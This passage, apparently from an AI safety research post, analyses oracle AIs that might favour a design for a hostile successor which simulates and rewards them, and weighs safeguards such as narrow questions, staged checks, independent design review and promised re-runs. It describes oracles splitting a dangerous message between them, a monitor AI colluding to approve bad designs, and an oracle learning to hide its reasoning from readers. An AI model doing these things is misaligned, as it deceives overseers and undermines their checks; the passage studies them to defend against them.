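
Asking an oracle to "design a successor" is unusually helpful to a simulator, because one answer can bring the simulator into existence. Asking narrower questions is a safeguard against steps 1 and 2. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle could be restricted to choosing from 32 designs written by people. It could not then add a hidden goal of running simulations, but it could still pick the worst design.

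Someone who needs a longer answer might divide it among several oracles. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a question has 1,024 possible answers but only messages of up to five bits are known to be safe, so two oracles could each supply five of the ten bits. But if nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can provide half of a dangerous message and share the benefit when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into parts, with people checking each answer and settling its reward before they ask the next part.

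Settling each reward early stops a later AI from changing it, but is weaker protection against a successor that could simulate all the episodes that contributed to its design and reward the favourable answer in each. Human checks on the answers still help. If the successor needed 20 slightly altered answers and people had a 10% chance of catching each one, all 20 would get through only about 12% of the time, assuming the checks were independent.

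The answers to some useful questions are also hard to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing an oracle's choice of research project by funding both that project and a randomly chosen one, then basing the oracle's reward on how much better its choice does. This could work for components such as a training method or a way of inspecting neural networks. It would be reckless for complete successors, because people would have to build and run two of them to score one answer.

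### Independent checks of the design

If people do ask for a complete design, they can have others examine it before building anything. The checkers would look for a goal of running simulations, or a decision rule that would lead the successor to reward past helpers. Armstrong noted that AIs that only look forward would have no motive to use earlier oracles in this way. Checking the successor's decision rule therefore targets step 3, while rejecting suspicious designs targets step 1.

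Good checks protect people by lowering both the favourable design's expected mark and the chance that its successor will ever exist. Suppose the checkers catch half of the favourable designs, give them zero and refuse to build them. The expected mark falls to 0.425 and the threshold rises to about 32%. Under narrow SSA, an oracle that expected to give in would still think it had about a 50% chance of being in a simulation, so it would give in. If the checkers catch more than about 63%, the threshold is above the probability of being in a simulation and the oracle gives the honest design. Under SIA, they would have to catch more than 99.9% to get the honest design.

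An AI can help check the design, but the successor could simulate the checker too and reward it for approving. Mallen thinks an AI that seeks reward only for its own episode has no straightforward reason to collude with the AI it monitors, because hiding misbehaviour puts its own reward at risk. He makes an exception for a monitor that expects the misbehaving AI to gain control and reward it afterwards.

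People could also read the oracle's reasoning and reject its answer if it considers rewards from someone other than its developers. This would reveal a captured oracle that reasoned openly. But if developers trained the oracle not to write such passages, it might learn to leave that reasoning out of the text and still act on it.

### Rival simulators

A second simulator that rewards honesty can offset the hostile one. An oracle that sees a 10% chance that it is in a hostile simulation, and is otherwise sure that it is real, prefers the favourable design. Suppose it also sees a 6% chance that it is in a simulation that gives the honest design 1 and the favourable design 0, which leaves an 84% chance that it is real. The honest design is then worth 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.816, and the favourable one is worth 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.814. The oracle gives the honest design, even though the hostile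 simulation is still more probable than the one that rewards honesty.

The laboratory could provide this rival itself, by promising to re-run the episode and reward the honest design if the oracle gives it. Each successor would then exist only if the real oracle had chosen its design. Let *q* be the oracle's credence that the real instance gives the favourable design, and suppose that the hostile successor would run 1,000 simulations. A causal oracle stays honest as long as *q* is below these values:

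| Re-runs promised after an honest design | Limit on *q* under narrow SSA | Limit on *q* under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

Under narrow SSA, a single promised re-run makes a large difference, and more than 100 add almost nothing. Under SIA, the limit depends on how many re-runs each side would do. If the hostile successor ran a million simulations, the laboratory would also need a million to keep the limit at 50%. Either side could respond by promising more, as in the "brain race" that Elga disliked.

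The promise also works on a policy-level reasoner that averages over episodes. With 1,000 re-runs on each side, always being honest earns an average of 0.99990, and always giving the favourable design earns 0.99985. The small difference comes from the real episode, where honesty earns 0.05 more.

People would have to keep their promise to re-run the oracle after they already had the honest design, when the re-runs could no longer affect it. They might do so simply because they had promised, and the re-runs would take little compute if the oracle saw only text. But they would need to keep the oracle's weights and the request, so they could not also delete these records as a safeguard. If the oracle gave the favourable design anyway, the hostile successor would inherit everything it needed to re-run the oracle itself.

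Simulators that exist whatever the oracle answers compete in a similar way. Under SIA, a 1% chance of a hostile simulator with 1,000 re-runs has about the same influence as a 50% chance of a friendly one with 20. People who seemed likely to keep control of the future would therefore need far fewer re-runs than a hostile AI that seemed unlikely to gain it. Mallen recommends making continued developer control look both likely and desirable to reward-seeking AIs. If the oracle expects a hostile AI to end up with most of the world's computers, a promise from the laboratory may not be enough, because that AI could carry out more re-runs than people could.
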